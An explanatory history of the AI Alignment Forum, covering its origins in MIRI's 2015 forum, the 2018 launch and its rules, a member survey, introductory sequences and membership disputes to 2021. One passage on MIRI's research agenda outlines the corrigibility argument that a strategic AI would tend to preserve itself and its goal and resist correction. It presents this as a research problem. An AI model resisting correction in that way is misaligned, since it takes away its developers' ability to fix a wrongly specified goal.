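# The AI Alignment Forum: its origins, its 2018 launch post and its later role

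## From MIRI's research forum to the July 2018 beta

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Anyone can read it, but only selected members can post without review. The team behind LessWrong, an open discussion site on reasoning and AI, opened the forum in beta in July 2018 and launched it on 29 October. It replaced a narrower research forum that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research nonprofit in Berkeley, had opened in 2015.

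Alignment is also the name of the research field that works on the problem. The problem arises because developers can seldom write down exactly what they want. They give a system a stand-in for the goal, and a capable system may do very well on the stand-in while missing the goal. More capable systems can do more harm this way, so part of the field tries to work out in advance what would be true of machines smarter than their designers. Older texts call roughly the same subject "Friendly AI" or "value alignment", among other names.

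The field was tiny before 2018. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a survey on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, found that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did almost all of the work in 2014, spending $1.75 million between them. Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and reached perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some explicit programme on AI safety, which includes alignment. Head counts are even rougher than these figures. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours later put the number of researchers in 2017 at about 30. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and another 500 in non-technical work.

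### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI explained in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) that many early users of MIRI's forum came from a closed email group on decision theory, the formal study of how an agent ought to choose. Others had written on the subject for LessWrong. That site grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and others began writing in 2006. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, moved to LessWrong in 2009, and his daily essays there on how to think more accurately attracted a large readership.

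Alignment was one of many topics on LessWrong. Benja Fallenstein, who set up MIRI's forum with the programmer Elliott Jin, wrote in *Welcome!*, a post from before the forum had a name, that such research had "never been entirely on topic" there. In March 2015, MIRI told LessWrong's readers that academics it sent to the decision theory posts wondered why people on the same site were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. Fallenstein also wanted the forum to help MIRI publish sooner. MIRI had a backlog of unpublished results because explaining to strangers why a result mattered took more work than writing the result down, and the forum's audience would already share the background.

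The harder question was who could post. While still looking for a name, MIRI told LessWrong readers that it planned to have a fairly small group with mathematical training write and to let everyone else read. One reader pointed out that MathOverflow, a very successful question-and-answer site for research mathematics, had a different policy, and advised MIRI to be clear about its reasons for departing from it. The organisers consulted two of MathOverflow's founders, Anton Geraschenko and David Zureick-Brown, and settled on a system of tiers. An outsider with a Facebook login could post a link to something published elsewhere, which only members could see at first. One "Like" from a member allowed other members to reply, and a second made the link public. Outsiders who had linked to good work of their own could then expect an invitation to join. The AI Alignment Forum later used a different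 system, but it also let everyone read, limited posting to a few people, and allowed those people to bring in work from outside.

MIRI opened the site to the public on 18 March 2015 as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Members had already been posting privately for several months. Early posts included "Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality" by Vladimir Slepnev, whom Fallenstein credited with the initial push for the forum, and "Stable self-improvement as a research problem" by Paul Christiano.

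LaVictoire took the subject matter from MIRI's technical agenda. Some of it concerned situations in which other agents, or the agent itself, predict what the agent will do. Standard decision theory and game theory lead to poor choices in these situations. Another topic was logical uncertainty, or how to assign sound probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has neither proved nor refuted. Textbook models of rational belief assume that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real machine can do. Work on corrigibility, meaning a system's openness to correction, started from the argument that a system capable of strategic thinking will tend to preserve itself and its current goal, since otherwise the goal is less likely to be achieved. Such a system therefore has a reason to resist correction if its developers specified the goal wrongly. A machine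 that rewrites itself also needs grounds for trusting its successor, and simple models of that trust run into an obstacle related to Gödel's result that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.

The list of excluded subjects immediately caused an argument. The first version excluded recent advances in AI and machine learning, along with anything that nobody could yet usefully model in mathematics. One LessWrong reader worried that this would encourage formalism for show, and LaVictoire softened the wording. The revised list excluded "non-technical philosophizing" and general advances in machine learning, unless a post applied them to a relevant problem. Another reader called the forum an ivory tower and argued at length that theory and engineering advance together, and that the first advanced AI would probably be a patchwork of special techniques with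 little resemblance to MIRI's idealised models. This critic thought researchers would learn more from building a recommendation engine that respected its makers' values, which would also do some good in the meantime.

A researcher working for MIRI replied that the problem is easier with unlimited computing power, and that it is hard to say much about the realistic version before making progress on the ideal one. The researcher added that some posts on machine learning would be on topic, such as one on whether deep learning systems can learn human values, but not one on how well they perform at standard tasks. The critic was not persuaded, objecting that nobody has unlimited computing power.

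### LessWrong rebuilt

LessWrong's activity had fallen steadily through 2015 and 2016, and some people had declared the site dead. It ran on a copy of Reddit's code from about 2009, and almost every developer who tried to contribute gave up, according to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017). Matthew Graves had taken on reviving the site, but he wrote in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017) that he lacked some of the core skills and never quite had the time. Oliver Habryka joined him in 2017 and did most of the work. Ben Pace ran the project with Habryka, and Raymond Arnold wrote code part-time. The money came from donations of $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, who had also helped Habryka with the site's architecture.

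The rebuilt version, LessWrong 2.0, opened to the public on 20 September 2017, three months after its first welcome post, according to the dates in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Graves promised a vote among users with more than 1,000 karma, the score a user earns from other people's votes. If they rejected the new version, LessWrong would probably become an archive. The vote took place in March 2018, and the new code took over the old address. Four months later, the same code was also running the beta of the AI Alignment Forum.

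Some of the thinking behind the AI Alignment Forum is already visible in Habryka's plans for LessWrong. He endorsed Anna Salamon's argument that a community working on very hard problems, including technical AI safety, needs a single conversation. People should be able to assume that others have read the same posts, and good arguments should get answers rather than go unnoticed on one of a dozen blogs. Habryka also wanted users to publish mainly on their own pages, with moderators and high-scoring members promoting the best work to the front page. He thought naive writing by beginners was unavoidable and even useful to its writers, but he wanted to spare everyone else from having to read it.

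### The beta announcement

Arnold announced the beta on LessWrong on 10 July 2018, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The LessWrong team and the people running MIRI's forum had been talking for several months about using the new code for a successor. Arnold wrote that parts of the old site's design made it somewhat difficult to maintain and made it harder to bring in new researchers. Its scope had also become a problem, because agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents that gave the old forum its name, was only one approach to aligning artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities). The AI landscape had changed, and Arnold thought researchers taking other approaches needed to be in the same conversation.

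On scope, Arnold came close to conceding what critics of the off-topic list had argued in 2015, though he did not mention them or judge the value of MIRI's theoretical work. The complaints about upkeep and recruitment are harder to assess because he gave no figures for either.

Arnold also explained why the discussion could not just move to LessWrong. He wrote that much of LessWrong's value had come from technical alignment research, and that doing this research in the open had let newcomers catch up and take part. But he thought a semi-private forum would better meet at least some of the researchers' needs. The beta was meant to combine the two approaches. Only invited members could write on the forum, but whatever they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could respond. To start the test, the team copied over some LessWrong posts that seemed to fit and asked a few people to write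 new ones. Arnold called it a fairly major experiment and asked researchers and LessWrong users for their opinion.

### First reactions

One LessWrong reader hated that the site now displayed differences in status, since only people with a moderator's approval received the special omega marks and votes. If the team had to rank its users, the reader asked, could it at least avoid rubbing it in? There was also some enthusiasm for dividing LessWrong into specialised sections, as long as people could choose among them. A reader with no interest in technical AI work wanted an option to hide the forum's posts, and was offered a new feature of GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong. It marked forum posts with a blue icon and could list them on a separate page. Although this highlighted the posts instead of hiding them, it earned warm thanks.

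The wish to filter also had a practical cause, which was the rush of posts when the beta opened. One reader asked whether they were imports or a sample of the normal volume. In fact, participants in MIRI's summer fellowship programme had spent a day writing up their ideas for the new forum. MIRI's *August 2018 Newsletter* (2018) calls the day a "blogathon" and lists some of the resulting posts, including "Dependent Type Theory and Zero-Shot Reasoning" and "Conceptual Problems with Utility Functions". Several readers could not absorb so much technical writing at once, and thought each post would have had more discussion if the organisers had spread them out. The organisers had not expected so many posts, since the previous year's fellows had produced about two. They had also hoped that publishing everything together would lead the fellows to comment on one another's work, but this happened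 less than they wanted.

Another question was whether forum authors would see replies on LessWrong or mostly ignore them. Arnold answered that the team was still working this out and that much would depend on the number and quality of the comments. In early feedback, forum authors said they wanted LessWrong comments to be easier to find.

The most detailed complaints concerned mathematical notation, which mattered because the site was replacing a mathematics forum. They came from a researcher who had written for the old forum and relied heavily on LaTeX, the standard system for typesetting formulas. Definitions of custom symbols became invisible once entered, and the author could no longer edit them. Copied and pasted formulas stayed invisibly linked, so that changing one changed the other, and the researcher reported briefly doubting their own sanity. On the old forum, an author could write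 a post in a separate program and paste it in as plain text. The new editor gave no access to the underlying text, which would also make it laborious to turn a post into a paper later.

Habryka had not seen the linking bug before and warned that it might be hard to fix because it involved an outside software library. He was unsure about adding a special field for symbol definitions because it would distract the great majority of LessWrong authors, who never use formulas, but he was willing to consider one for the forum alone. He promised support for formulas in the site's plain-text editor within weeks, and it arrived on schedule. *LW Update 2018-08-10* (2018) introduced a new text processor that followed the conventions of Pandoc, a document converter. The old forum had also followed these conventions, so authors again had something close to what they had used there.

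Accounts of the beta differ. Arnold wrote in July about preparing a closed test. In the launch post of 29 October, the team referred to "a few months of open beta", while Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, a guest post on MIRI's site the same day, gave its length as two months. The launch came a little over three and a half months after the announcement. A closed phase in July and August followed by an open one would roughly fit all three statements, but neither Arnold nor Habryka gave a date for such a change.

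Habryka's guest post also said that the team planned to shut down the old forum over the following weeks, and had worked with MIRI to import all of its content and forward every old address to the matching page on the new site. He wrote that MIRI had built and maintained the old forum for the past two years, but it had been open to the public for more than three and a half. Because of the import, the AI Alignment Forum holds posts that predate it, including the early 2015 post in which MIRI proposed its system of Likes and links and asked the first members for their opinions.

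## The October 2018 launch post and the rules it set

*Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)* (2018) set out the forum's purpose and rules in a series of questions and answers. Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock, who wrote it and were the forum's whole development team, described it as still in progress. They thanked two funding bodies for their support, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Grants programme. They also thanked Nick Beckstead, Matt Wage and Eric Rogstad, who had already given money for the rebuilding of LessWrong. They did not state any amounts.

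### The case for a forum

The team wrote that its first priority was "obviously" to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned AI. It did not argue that such outcomes were likely, presumably because its readers already took the danger seriously. It argued that an online hub for alignment research was the best contribution it could add to what others were already doing. The hub would give the field's leading researchers a place to discuss new ideas and would help newcomers join them.

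The team wanted a hub because it thought that solving alignment would take a large number of researchers, in many organisations and with significantly different approaches, and that the field had to be able to coordinate them. Two decades earlier, it wrote, it might have put its effort into a conference or a journal. A forum now looked more promising because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review", which would help the field form good standards and methods.

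The claim about speed is easy to accept, since a reader can answer a post within the hour and journal referees often take months. The claim that forum review is more comprehensive is less obvious, and the team offered no evidence for it. Many people may read a post, but none of them has to, whereas a journal editor finds a few people to read the whole paper and can delay publication until the author has dealt with their objections.

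The launch post also explained why the field needed another website. It listed five places that already published alignment research: OpenAI's blog, the DeepMind Safety Research blog, MIRI's old forum, Paul Christiano's site AI-Alignment.com, and LessWrong. According to the post, none of them was set up for discussion among the 50 to 100 people working in the field, and where discussion did happen, it was unclear what writers could assume readers knew. Benja Fallenstein had given a similar reason for MIRI's forum in 2015, when the need to explain results to strangers was delaying publication.

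This argument is strongest against the blogs. A laboratory's blog publishes that laboratory's work and is a poor place for a rival group to reply at length. DeepMind's blog was also very new, and MIRI announced it in the same newsletter as the forum's launch. The argument is weaker against LessWrong, which already hosted alignment discussion and which the new forum relied on for everyone without an invitation. The team's complaint about LessWrong was therefore essentially about its mixed audience.

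Coordinating "a large number of researchers" is in some tension with admitting only 50 to 100 people. The team gave the same range for the number of people working in the field, so it seems to have thought that the membership could cover nearly all of them. That was plausible in 2018, since Benjamin Todd later estimated that the field had only about 30 researchers in 2017. But the team also said that membership would grow "rarely and slowly", so the forum could represent the whole field only while the field stayed small.

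### Members and moderators

The first members were researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind, OpenAI, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and their collaborators. They could post and comment directly. As a rule of thumb, anything they would mention to a colleague in their lab or someone at a research workshop was welcome. This standard was much looser than the list of topics on MIRI's forum.

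In 2021, an administrator replying to a complaint titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* said the forum was closed because almost every researcher the team consulted while setting it up had said they would not take part in an open one. The launch post had not explained why researchers needed a closed forum.

Outsiders could apply through a small form in the corner of the site. The team meant it for regular LessWrong contributors who wanted to point to their best work, and for full-time researchers in neighbouring fields. In his guest post for MIRI, Habryka described a second route. If members often promoted someone's writing and gave it a lot of karma, the software would automatically recommend that person to the moderators as a possible member. Neither his post nor the launch post gave a threshold.

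In practice, invitations also depended on reputation. When a LessWrong user asked about this in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, someone who handled invitations named three likely routes: writing good LessWrong comments that ended up on the forum, having done alignment work that this person recognised and thought good, or attending an event whose participants the team wanted as members. The user replied that more detail about the expected standard would encourage people to apply.

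The team did not want to make all these judgements itself. It planned to appoint one moderator each from CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, with the power to invite members, because these people would know the field and their colleagues much better than the site's designers did. It was still talking to candidates at the launch, and promised to add their names to the post once it had confirmed them. It never added the names, though the post still includes the promise.

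In an open thread on alignment, which GreaterWrong (2019) dates to 4 October 2019, a user asked how posts got from LessWrong to the forum. The answer listed eight people who could move them. Habryka, Pace and Matthew Graves had the final say. The other five were Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, Rohin Shah of CHAI, and Victoria Krakovna and Richard Ngo of DeepMind. OpenAI was the only one of the four organisations with nobody on the list. It is not clear that the same people could also invite members. In 2021 the team wrote in *Welcome & FAQ!* that an independent board, with representatives of major alignment organisations, oversaw important decisions, but it did not name the board's members.

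### Crossposting, promotion and karma

The forum and LessWrong shared accounts and, as in the beta, everything members wrote on the forum also appeared on LessWrong. Writing on LessWrong appeared on the forum only if someone promoted it.

This was the main change since July. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Arnold had written that only an administrator could mark a LessWrong comment for display on the forum. According to the detailed rules in the October launch post, every member could now do this, for posts as well as comments, but elsewhere in the post the team wrote that moderators would do the moving. The answer in the 2019 thread suggests how the two statements fit together. By then any member could move a comment, but only the eight people on the list could move a post, and other members could suggest one. The software moved a comment automatically when a member replied on the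 forum to a non-member.

The rules let people whose writing had been promoted to the forum keep full ownership of it and respond directly to members' comments on it. They could also vote on the forum, as Arnold had promised in July. In the discussion under the launch post, the team confirmed that once a single item had been promoted, its author could earn forum karma and cast votes that changed the forum's totals.

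The following example uses invented numbers to show how these rules work together. Every vote in it counts for one point, although on the real sites votes from users with more karma can count for more.

A student who is not a member of the Alignment Forum reads one of its posts on LessWrong and comments on it there. Ten LessWrong users who have no vote on the forum vote for the comment, giving it a LessWrong score of 10. Anyone with a LessWrong account can reply to it, but people reading the same discussion on the forum do not see it.

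Then a member promotes the comment, so it appears on the forum as well as on LessWrong. Four forum members vote for it, and each vote raises both its scores. The main score on LessWrong, which combines karma from both sites, rises from 10 to 14, and the forum score rises from 0 to 4. LessWrong readers see both scores, but forum readers see only the 4. If six more LessWrong users without a forum vote then upvote the comment, its main score rises to 20 and its forum score stays at 4.

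If one of the members also replies to the comment on the forum, the software copies the reply to LessWrong, and the student can answer it on either site. A second outsider would have to comment on LessWrong, and forum readers would see that comment only if someone promoted it too. The student now has a score and a vote on the forum, but still cannot start a new post there.

The separate scores let researchers see what other researchers thought of a piece of writing, without the votes of a much larger general readership. Arnold had given this as their purpose in July. However, a newcomer's comment could do well on LessWrong and still not appear on the forum if no member noticed it. A member who used GreaterWrong also complained under the launch post about having to go to LessWrong after each comment and move it to the forum by hand.

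### What the first invitees wanted

The team had surveyed everyone it invited to the beta, and 34 people answered. The team asked them to imagine seeing one post a day and to rate how often they would want each of eight kinds of content. A score of 1 meant once a year, 2 once every three to four months, 3 once every one to two months, 4 once every one to two weeks, and 5 once every three days, or a third of all posts.

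| Kind of content | Mean score |
|---|---|
| New theoretical alignment research, typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New alignment research using machine learning, typical of the safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Good informal discussion of research methods, background assumptions and the reasons for choosing an agenda | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations and summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
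| Formal or nearly formal work on interesting topics with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Good informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| New technical ideas that clearly have nothing to do with alignment but may interest regulars | 2.2 |
| Ordinary forecasting of artificial general intelligence, with no special bearing on alignment | 2.2 |

The respondents wanted nearly as much machine learning as theory, and almost as much informal discussion of methods. MIRI's forum had largely excluded both, so the scores support the team's decision to widen the scope, at least among these 34 people.

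The averages do not show that theory was more popular than machine learning. The team published only averages, but if individual answers typically lay about one point from the mean, each average would have a sampling error of about 0.17, almost as large as the 0.2 gap between the top two. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for sampling error to explain. The averages are also hard to interpret because the scale's steps are uneven. Going from 3 to 4 means seeing something roughly four times as often, while going from 2 to 3 means seeing it only a little more than twice as often.

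A more serious limit is that the respondents were a selected group. The team chose whom to invite and did not say how many people it invited. If the invitees were roughly the same 50 to 100 people as the first members, between a third and two thirds of them replied, and those were probably the keener ones. The survey is a fair guide to what the forum's early users hoped to read, but it is much less reliable for the views of alignment researchers who were not invited or did not reply.

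Another question was whether the link with LessWrong would make people contribute more or less to the forum, on a scale from 0 to 6 with 3 for "doesn't matter". The 34 answers had a mean of 3.7 and a median of 3, and only one was below 3. So at least 17 people must have chosen exactly 3, and at most 16 expected the link to make them contribute more. The result was good news for the team, but researchers who disliked LessWrong may have been less likely to join the beta or fill in its survey.

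Finally, the respondents predicted that together they would write 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day, or about one post every five weeks and one comment every eleven days per person. The team promised, with a winking emoticon, to report on everyone's accuracy in a year.

### The three introductory sequences

The team had arranged for three sequences of posts introducing major approaches to alignment, and planned to publish about one post a day from them for the first six to eight weeks. The sequences alone would supply about as many posts as the respondents had forecast. Habryka said the sequences and the link with LessWrong were the two main ways the forum would make it easier to start doing alignment research. The team hoped that newcomers would ask questions in the comments and that experts would help correct the drafts.

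*Embedded Agency*, by Garrabrant and Demski, came first. Its opening post appeared on launch day, and MIRI (2018) also published it on its own blog. Textbook models treat an agent and its environment as two separate things that exchange actions and observations. A real robot is part of the world it acts on, so it has to reason about something larger than itself, and it may be able to change its own workings. The sequence explains why the standard theory of rational choice fails in this situation. Much of this was the old forum's subject matter, but Garrabrant and Demski wrote for readers new to it and offered a shorter version in drawings.

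Shah wrote part of *Value Learning* and compiled the rest from the best public writing he could find. The first half is about "ambitious" value learning, in which an AI system observes human behaviour and infers a utility function, a complete numerical ranking of outcomes, that it can safely maximise. Shah asked whether anyone could make this work. Because it looked so difficult, he planned to ask next whether an AI system needs such a function at all, and how else developers could use techniques for inferring preferences.

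The third sequence, *Iterated Amplification*, was by Christiano, who was then at OpenAI. The approach starts with a weak AI system that its developers can trust. According to LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification*, they use each system to build a slightly more capable one that is still aligned, then repeat the process. In a typical version, a person splits a hard task into pieces that the current system can handle and combines the answers, and the developers train the next system on the results. The aim is to supervise work that people could neither do nor judge directly. Christiano and Amodei wrote in *Amplifying AI training* that OpenAI had explored the method only in a preliminary way. Christiano (2018) devoted the first part of the sequence to defining the problem, and included a post on what "AI alignment" should mean.

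MIRI, CHAI and OpenAI each had a sequence, so a newcomer who read all three would meet approaches that had little in common. However, one reader who entered the field in late 2021 found the illustrated *Embedded Agency* a confusing place to begin. The reader had started there because the team had put it at the top of its reading list, and later came to appreciate it.

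## Newcomers, membership disputes and rule changes, 2018 to 2021

By August 2021, several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments on the forum, according to the team's updated *Welcome & FAQ!*. From the launch to the end of that month, they averaged about 1.9 posts and 8.7 comments a day. This was about twice the posts and nearly three times the comments that the 34 respondents to the 2018 survey had predicted they would write together.

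The respondents did not necessarily underestimate themselves, because the totals cover everyone who wrote on the forum, while the forecast covered only the 34 respondents. If those 34 people had matched their forecast exactly, they would have written about 1,000 posts and 3,300 comments, and others would have written half the posts and almost two thirds of the comments. The totals are also rounded and may include posts that the team imported from MIRI's forum. The team reprinted the survey's table of interests in the 2021 FAQ but did not return to the forecasts.

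The team still estimated that the forum had 50 to 100 members. Oliver Habryka said earlier in 2021 that most people with posts on the forum were not members, so most of its writers had relied on someone else to bring their work over from LessWrong.

### Learning the field from public writing

The launch post had promised to help newcomers join the field. The strongest claim of success comes from *the lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), a fundraising appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that now runs both sites. According to the appeal, learning enough from public writing to contribute to the field in 2017 was practically impossible or took more than 200 hours, but by 2020 many people could find a way into the field by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best material on LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure repeated the passage in its next annual appeal and said it largely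 stood by it.

Lightcone did not explain how it arrived at these hours. As support it quoted Rohin Shah, who wrote in 2020 that the forum had "improved our pedagogic materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10", but he was rating the quality of the material and gave no learning times. He had also written one of the introductory sequences and helped to moderate the forum, so he was not an independent judge. Even so, he gave the material only 3 out of 10, which suggests that the field went from having almost nothing for beginners to having something usable but poor.

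In one of Lightcone's more specific testimonials, Evan Hubinger said that Alex Zhu's 2018 FAQ on Paul Christiano's research agenda first made him feel that he understood the whole agenda. He thought the FAQ was a major factor in his decision to work on the agenda. Lightcone argued that Zhu might have put the same effort into understanding Christiano without a public site, but that Eliezer Yudkowsky would not have read the result and nobody else would have seen Yudkowsky's reply. Christiano had his own alignment blog, but he published "What failure looks like", one of the forum's top-voted posts, only on the forum. These examples show that public writing reached some people who went on to do important work, but they provide little information about people who tried to learn from the forum and gave up.

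Many people came to a Cambridge reading group on AI safety papers, could not follow the discussion and left. The organisers later recalled that the standard advice to beginners in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum and talk to researchers. They thought this was poor advice because a list of blog posts has no structure, and an amateur cannot easily tell an important post from a half-baked one or know what to read first. One of them worked with Richard Ngo on a curriculum, which became the AI Safety Fundamentals course. Some researchers objected that serious people could work through the original material by themselves, as they had done. When the organisers opened the course's second round to online applicants during the pandemic, 230 people applied.

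Both accounts could be right. Lightcone's figure of 20 to 30 hours covered only the best material, and a beginner needed someone to identify it. In the 2021 FAQ, the team recommended four sequences: the three from the launch and Ngo's "AGI Safety from First Principles".

### Why researchers stayed away

The forum also needed established researchers to write on it. *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, written in 2019 just after a retreat with many of these researchers, reported that the vast majority did not post or comment on LessWrong or the forum, or did so much less than the writer would have liked. Many knew the sites and read at least some of the posts.

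The writer had not had a chance to ask them why, but listed some possible deterrents, including harsh criticism, downvotes, getting no response and leaving a public record of having been wrong. Some of these also kept out bad writing, but people differ in how much they mind them, so criticism harsh enough to discourage a thick-skinned person from posting bad work would also discourage a sensitive person from posting good work. The writer suggested trying the forum without downvotes, and letting two people hold a live discussion, publish it as a single post and share the votes it received.

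Several people replied that writing took too much effort. One said quick comments would reflect badly on their author, even though people would excuse the same mistakes in conversation. Another found that readers expected the polish of LessWrong's best-known essayists, when researchers wanted informal conversations. Shah had moved one technical discussion from the comments to private messages, and estimated that he and the other researcher came to understand each other about five times as fast. The main reason was that they could reply immediately. It also helped that they did not have to justify every statement to onlookers, although newcomers needed that kind of explanation to follow a public discussion. Shah doubted he would understand the messages himself two months later, and published a summary instead.

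Shah held back mainly because few people on the forum shared his outlook. He wrote that most of its readers held a set of assumptions that he first called "the MIRI viewpoint" and then, because that was not quite accurate, "viewpoint X". He associated it with a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions. People who held it wanted each idea to connect through logical steps to a complete solution, and they preferred precision to methods that could tolerate errors. Shah thought some of this was reasonable in moderation, but he expected critical comments from that perspective to be of little use to him and still felt obliged to answer them.

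When the thread's author asked for examples, Shah pointed to the votes on his own *Value Learning* sequence. The third chapter, which contained the view he wanted to get across, had received fewer votes than most of the first two, which he had written to help people with viewpoint X see why someone might think as he did. He also attributed all of the forum's last 20 or so posts to viewpoint X, leaving aside newsletters and a retrospective, and could not really remember any comments from outside it.

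This evidence is suggestive but limited. Shah classified the posts himself, using a category he had deliberately left undefined, and 20 posts are only about ten days' output at the forum's average rate. Readers often drop out of a long sequence, which could explain the lower votes for the third chapter. This explains less well why some posts in the first chapter, on the misspecification of goals, also did worse than their neighbours. Another participant independently looked through the list of forum members and thought it represented viewpoint X much better than it represented the field. If they were right, the forum was not providing the mix of theory and machine learning that its first invitees had asked for.

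The participant who had checked the membership list also disliked the omega marks and separate karma, which some LessWrong readers had complained about during the beta. The participant thought these features made forum members look like officially approved experts, and that votes risked pulling researchers towards the average taste of LessWrong. In the participant's view, the field would gain more from people who found their own way into alignment than from people who followed what was popular on the site.

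Shah was not sure that anyone needed to intervene. He already discussed his work outside the forum with people who shared or understood his viewpoint, many of them at CHAI. The thread's author would have preferred those conversations to happen online, where students, independent researchers and people at other organisations could follow them. Private discussion worked well for Shah but did little to further the launch post's aim of bringing different approaches together in public. When asked where else researchers discussed alignment as a group, the thread's author knew only of a quiet private mailing list run by the Future of Humanity Institute.

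### The 2021 membership complaint

Peter Hase, a PhD student, applied for forum membership three times and never received an answer. Hase worked on interpretability, the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs, and wrote a review, "Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers", with Owen Shen, who was already a forum member. They worked on it from August 2020 to April 2021. Hase applied twice in 2020 and once more before the review came out.

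Shen contacted a moderator on Hase's behalf in December 2020 and again the week before publication. The moderator suggested posting the review on LessWrong and having it promoted to the forum, but Shen posted it directly on the forum from his own account. This left Hase unable to reply to comments on his own work, although the moderator offered to promote any replies he wrote on LessWrong. After publication, the moderator told them that Hase would not become a member and that nobody was currently in charge of admitting people. He promised to raise this with the team, but soon wrote that he was too busy to look into it for a few weeks and that they should try another moderator.

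Hase described all this in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021). Habryka apologised and answered at length. He said the problem with replies was a bug and promised to fix it that week. The software let a post's main author respond to comments but did not let co-authors do so.

Hase first complained that the application process was opaque and depended on personal connections. Habryka replied that the team kept the forms as information for the next time it invited people, rather than as applications that needed an answer. He said it almost never invited anyone without a long record of good alignment work. He also said that messages sent through the site's chat button usually got a response within 24 hours, but Hase had never realised that it was a chat button.

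Habryka said the delay was partly because Shen had used Facebook Messenger to contact someone who was not very involved with the forum. That person was Ben Pace, who had co-written the launch post and in 2019 was one of the eight people who could move posts to the forum. In an earlier discussion of invitations, an administrator had also admitted that for a time nobody had been paying active attention to promoting posts or adding users, so the problem was not limited to how Shen had made contact.

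Hase accepted that the standard could be high but pointed out that the form did not describe it. He asked for an acceptance rate or examples of successful candidates, and whether his own record was good enough. Habryka said it was not, unless Hase could add more highly relevant papers or excellent references. He also admitted that the team might have a blind spot, because interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science venues more easily than people working on agent foundations, and so he missed much of their work. He had recently come to think interpretability work was more important, and said he might later feel silly about having judged Hase below the bar. These admissions give some support to Shah's complaint from 2019, because Habryka helped decide whom to admit.

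### Whether the forum was closed

The second charge was that the forum shut out academics, people in industry and independent researchers. Hase thought this was especially damaging because much of the AI field still regarded concern about AI's long-term dangers as fringe. He wrote that candidates for professorships avoided the subject in their job talks for fear of losing an offer. If other researchers learned that the main forum was effectively closed, they might take the subject even less seriously.

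Habryka replied that closed discussion was normal in academia and that the forum had made alignment research more public. He had learned while setting it up that researchers did not want to join an open forum, and that they valued this one almost entirely because they could count on most posts and comments being worth reading. Anyone could still comment through LessWrong, which he considered far easier than commenting on a journal article.

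The two disagreed partly because they meant different things by "closed". Habryka meant that the site had a high standard for what appeared on it. Hase meant that people could not post and comment directly where the discussion took place. He thought academic discussion was open in that sense, since anyone could submit a paper to a conference and, if it was accepted, attend and take part. He had found it easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference than to get his review onto the forum.

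Shah had long thought that the forum's alignment discussion was easier for the public to read than most academic discussion. After following the argument, he decided that it was probably easier to contribute to as well. But he had never before thought of writing a LessWrong post as a way of submitting work to the forum, and he expected that academics would not either. Another member had used the forum for some time without realising that people regularly promoted comments from LessWrong. Outsiders had little chance of working out how to take part when even members did not know. The page also showed logged-out visitors a comment box, but if they logged in and were not members, the box and their text disappeared. Habryka said this was another bug.

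He also defended the high bar by comparing members to a journal's editors, because every member could promote other people's work. A member who had moved a few comments, but never anyone else's post, then asked whether this happened much. Habryka answered that a few users did almost all of the promotion and most did very little, but he still wanted to be careful about whom he gave the power to. That is a reason to restrict promotion, but Hase wanted to post, and the team could have let more people post without letting them promote others' work.

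Promotion was also unreliable. In the October 2019 open thread, a non-member complained that the selection seemed arbitrary. Only one of their posts had been promoted, while others that seemed more relevant had not, and the user worried that visitors would get a misleading impression of their research. Shah, who could promote posts, admitted that he did it "pretty haphazardly" and might never have promoted one he had not known about before it appeared.

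In the 2021 discussion, someone who had helped design the forum said that the standards for membership were high and inevitably opaque because it was hard to know who would make a good member. The designers had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, hoping that outsiders would be happy to post on LessWrong and wait for promotion. This person thought the arrangement was clearly not working, but feared that opening the forum would bring in many weak comments and that closing it again later would be much harder.

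### The tie to LessWrong

Hase did not want his review to appear only on LessWrong, which he saw as a site about rationality and expected most newcomers to see the same way. He also thought a connection with LessWrong could harm the reputation of AI safety. The site prominently displayed essays by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had become a controversial public figure after coverage in the *New York Times*. Hase thought AI safety might become as politicised as climate change if people associated it with one side of a cultural dispute.

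Habryka agreed that this was a valid concern. The team had counted it among the issues it discussed most when setting up the forum, and had decided that the benefits were worth the risk. Many of the researchers the team most wanted already checked LessWrong frequently, and people seldom keep visiting several separate sites. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed because too few people used them, and he thought a separate site would have failed too. Sharing code and data also saved a small, overworked team a great deal of engineering and moderation.

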